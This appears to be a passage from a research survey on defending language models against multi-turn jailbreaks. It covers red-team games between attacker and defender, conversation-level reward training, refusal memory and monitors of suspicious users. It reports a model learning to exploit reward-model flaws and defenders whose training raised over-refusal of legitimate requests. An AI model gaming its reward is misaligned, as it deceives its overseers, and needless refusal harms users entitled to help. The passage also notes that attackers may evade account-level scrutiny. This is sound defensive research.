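Two other features of the experiments limit what they show about conversations. The published algorithm sends the model each new prompt without the earlier messages, so it tests a search through related prompts more than the gradual build-up of a conversation. Han and Zhu also infer from the small number of blocked prompts that the defence is precise, but they didn't test it on legitimate users. A farm worker's question about pesticides might be close enough to a stored jailbreak for the agent to block it.

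### The Red Teaming Game

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced an earlier model of multi-turn attacks, the Red Teaming Game, in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, and sought a Nash equilibrium. In each round, the attacker and the defender send one message each. Each player's policy assigns probabilities to its next message given the dialogue so far. The game is zero-sum, and a player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each round, much as in a repeated game.

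Their training method keeps a population of attackers and a population of defenders. In each iteration, a new attacker trains against a random mix of the existing defenders, and a new defender trains against a mix of attackers. The method then records how every attacker performs against every defender and uses that table to compute the equilibrium mixes for the next iteration.

The experiments used 3-billion-parameter models and three-round conversations that began with a human-written prompt. Over 15 iterations, exploitability (the total that the two sides could gain by switching to best responses) fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. The success rate of the human-written prompts fell from 52% to 1%, and the trained attackers ended with a rate of about 10% in later rounds. When attacks succeeded often in one round, they tended to succeed even more often in the next, while a strong defence became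 stronger as the conversation went on. In a separate comparison, training with three to five rounds gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than training with one or two.

Because the payoffs are opposed and each side can randomize over models, the best defender in this game should be the same with or without commitment. The toxicity model scored each round separately, so a reply that was harmless in itself but made a later attack easier might have received no penalty in that round.

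### Training that rewards whole conversations

A defender's scores on single replies may not show how safe it is over a whole conversation. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that two defenders can have the same training loss on single replies even when one is never unsafe in a conversation of $T$ turns and the other is unsafe at every turn.

Multi-turn training doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it may still score each reply separately. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model continued its own conversations and received the average score of its replies as its reward, but it still learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

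Guo and colleagues instead judge each reply by what happens later in the conversation. At a given turn, the defender writes two alternative replies, and the conversation continues from each of them to the end. They then update the defender by comparing the two final rewards. They train the attacker and defender alternately for three iterations, with up to five rounds per conversation. The final attacker's success rate against Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 74.5% to 23.5%, while Zephyr's score for ordinary conversation barely changed.

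Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, combine the worst turn with the average, for models that accept images as well as text:

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar r$$

If nine turns score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.9, but with $\lambda$ at one half the reward is 0.45. A tutor model writes the attacks and adapts each follow-up to the defender's last reply. The full method, which also included imitating safe dialogues, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's multi-turn safety score from 24.66 to 64.89.

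*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards only the defender's final reply, which responds to the harmful request. Before each reply, the defender writes down what the user seems to want and then decides whether to comply or refuse. The paper calls this decision a commitment, but the defender makes it after reading the conversation, so it isn't a commitment in the game-theoretic sense.

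One ablation in *ShallowDefend* comes close to the danger described above. Spreading the reward over all the turns made the defender less safe and reduced over-refusal to its lowest level. *ShallowDefend* attributes this to the earlier turns being innocuous, so that rewarding them pushes the model towards compliance. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so the result does not show a defender losing its ability to deter.

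On Llama 3.1 8B, final-turn training raised the average share of safe replies on five tests from 59.9% to 90.4% or 92.9%, depending on the type of reward. Guo and colleagues' method reached 69.2% with the same data. The stricter defenders also refused more legitimate requests, and their refusal rate on XSB, a test of over-refusal, rose from 30% to at least 50%.

None of these three methods trains against an attacker who can decide that a conversation isn't worth starting. The attackers in Guo et al. and Hu et al. adapt what they write but always take part. Such training can teach a defender to anticipate later messages, but not to deter attackers from starting a conversation.

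### Carrying suspicion from turn to turn

A refusal does little good if the defender doesn't maintain it after the next message. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores whether or not they began with a firm refusal. However, safer first replies predicted safer conversations overall in the paper's regression.

Deterrence in the pesticide example also depends on the defender remembering its refusals. If an attacker can try five wordings of the follow-up without penalty, the defender must answer each one no more than 13% of the time to keep the attacker's overall chance of success below one half. Its payoff from legitimate users who ask once would then be only 0.12, less than the 0.3 from answering everyone. A defender that keeps refusing after its first refusal can still answer the first wording half the time, for a payoff of 0.45.

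Memory also helps the defender work out who is asking. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of attackers and 10% of legitimate users on the basis of the opening messages. A committed defender can then answer everyone without a flag and one in six of those with one. An attacker gets an answer with probability $0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5$, just low enough to deter the attempt, and the defender earns

$$0.81 + 0.09/6 = 0.825$$

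A defender that decides turn by turn answers at the same rates in equilibrium, but a quarter of the attackers take part and its payoff is 0.75. The monitor therefore raises both defenders' payoffs and halves the advantage of commitment, from 0.15 to 0.075. The monitor will help less if attackers learn to write openings that look like those of legitimate users.

Researchers have built monitors for this purpose. A different paper also named *TRACE* (2026) describes one monitor that links the people and things mentioned across a user's messages and classifies the resulting network, and another that filters a conversation as its content drifts towards danger. OpenAI's deployed systems refuse more strictly for higher-risk accounts, so suspicion from one conversation can affect the next. An attacker can't escape this stricter treatment by opening a new chat, but may be able to by opening a new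 account.
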